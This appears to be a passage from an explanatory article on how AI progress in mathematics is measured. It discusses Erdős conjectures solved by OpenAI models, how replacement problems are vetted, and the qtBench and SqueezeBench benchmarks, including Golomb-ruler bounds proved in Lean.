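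The release may also have used up the easiest conjectures. According to Hindustan Times, OpenAI's agents solved their hundreds of problems within weeks, so the company published in one day what a powerful new model had found in a large backlog. If the model tried all 68 conjectures, the 51 still unsolved would include those it failed on, and progress should slow until a stronger model arrives. If it tried only some, some of the others might be solved as soon as someone runs it on them. OpenAI hasn't published the failures, so nobody outside the company can tell which is true. Stronger models also keep arriving, which could speed up progress.

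The rate was high by past standards. In 2024 and the first eight months of 2025, 111 problems on Bloom's site changed from "open" to "solved", according to Quanta Magazine (2026). That is five to six a month across the whole site, and some of those solutions were already years old. In September and October 2026, six of the benchmark's conjectures were resolved each month, although the benchmark covers only a tenth of the problems that were open in August and Bloom had picked them for their difficulty.

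Erdős problems don't seem to have been unusually easy to solve compared with other open problems. *New Math from OpenAI* (thezvi, 2026) cites a ranking called Proof of Atlas, by which the October release included results on 90 of the top 500 open problems in mathematics, or 18%. On the Erdős list, 12 of the 63 conjectures still open on 1 September, or 19%, were resolved within two months. The percentages are close partly by coincidence, because the 18% comes from one release and the 19% from everyone's work over eight weeks, and some of OpenAI's results settle only special cases.

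*Q* (2026), a note from METR, which evaluates AI models, describes the rate at which problems on existing lists are solved as a crude metric of progress in mathematics. Its examples include Hilbert's problems, the Millennium Prize Problems and Ben Green's 100 open problems. Such counts, including the number of problems lost from the Erdős list, can't show whether a rise comes from better models or greater spending, so the official scores are still needed.

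### Replacing what is lost

Bloom left 587 open problems out of the benchmark, so Epoch AI could easily extend the list. Most of the additions would presumably be easier or less important than the original 68, which would help with the floor effect. But a score of 5% on an extended list of 100 conjectures wouldn't be comparable with 3% on the original 68. To compare them, Epoch AI would have to run the older models on the 32 new conjectures, at up to $9,600 per model, and could do so only while the companies still offered those models.

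New problems also need careful vetting. Yao and colleagues keep a reserve of candidates for *OpenFrontiers* to replace problems that turn out to be unsuitable. They rejected Erdős problem 986 because it overlapped with one they had already admitted. They also rejected Vaught's conjecture, a well-known problem in logic, because its usual form follows trivially from the continuum hypothesis. Choosing the reserve in advance also prevents anyone from picking replacements that suit a particular model.

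If Bloom instead drew up an equally selective list each year, each new list would leave out the problems AI had already solved, so it would probably be harder than the last. Models might score 3% in 2026, 2027 and 2028 while improving enormously. Running one model on two successive lists would show how much harder the second was, but only if the model solved enough problems on both. Two successes on one list and none on the other would be very weak evidence of a difference in difficulty.

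Other fields could supply problems too. *AI Discovery in Combinatorics* (Cainelli, Iraci and colleagues, 2026) introduced qtBench, a set of 29 open problems from algebraic combinatorics. In many of them, the task is to find what the coefficients of certain polynomials count. In a solved example, the polynomial is 1 + 2q + q² + q³ and the objects are the five paths that climb a 3 by 3 grid without dropping below its diagonal. A solution is a natural rule that assigns 0 to one path, 1 to two paths, 2 to one path and 3 to one path, and works the same way for grids of every size. One such rule counts the whole squares between the path and the diagonal.

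A list of open problems from another field would show whether success with Erdős problems carries over, but its scores would measure something different. In qtBench, a program can check the numbers for small cases, but it can't distinguish a natural rule from an arbitrary one that fits them. A language model makes that judgement first, and an expert has to confirm it. Such a list would also shrink as its problems are solved. Two of qtBench's 29 problems had published solutions before Cainelli and colleagues finished their paper.

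SqueezeBench avoids losing problems once they are solved by never asking for a final answer. One of its ten problems concerns Golomb rulers, which are sets of n marks in which no two pairs are the same distance apart. The shortest ruler with four marks has them at 0, 1, 4 and 6. No formula gives the shortest length for every n, so the benchmark keeps two functions as records, a lower bound and an upper bound on that length. To replace a record, a model must submit a new function and prove in Lean that it is a valid bound, nowhere worse than the current record, and better for at least one n. The new function then becomes the record.

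This design has also avoided the floor effect so far, because small improvements count. Starting from elementary bounds, agents using Claude Opus 5 improved all 20 records, with 82 accepted submissions in 18.9 hours. Agents using the newer Claude Fable 5.1 and Opus 5.5 then improved 19 of them again. For a Golomb ruler with 28 marks, where the true minimum is 585, the record upper bound fell from 1,570 to 585 and the record lower bound rose from 529 to 536. But most of these improvements were known results that the agents formalized. Only one record, for a problem about triangles in graphs, may go beyond the published literature. Manrique and colleagues acknowledge that their benchmark would stagnate if no system could improve any record.

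Comparing models over time is still difficult, because a later model faces stronger records than an earlier one did. Manrique and colleagues recommend starting every model from the same set of records with the same budget. But improvements on an old set are already public, so a newer model may have learned them in training.
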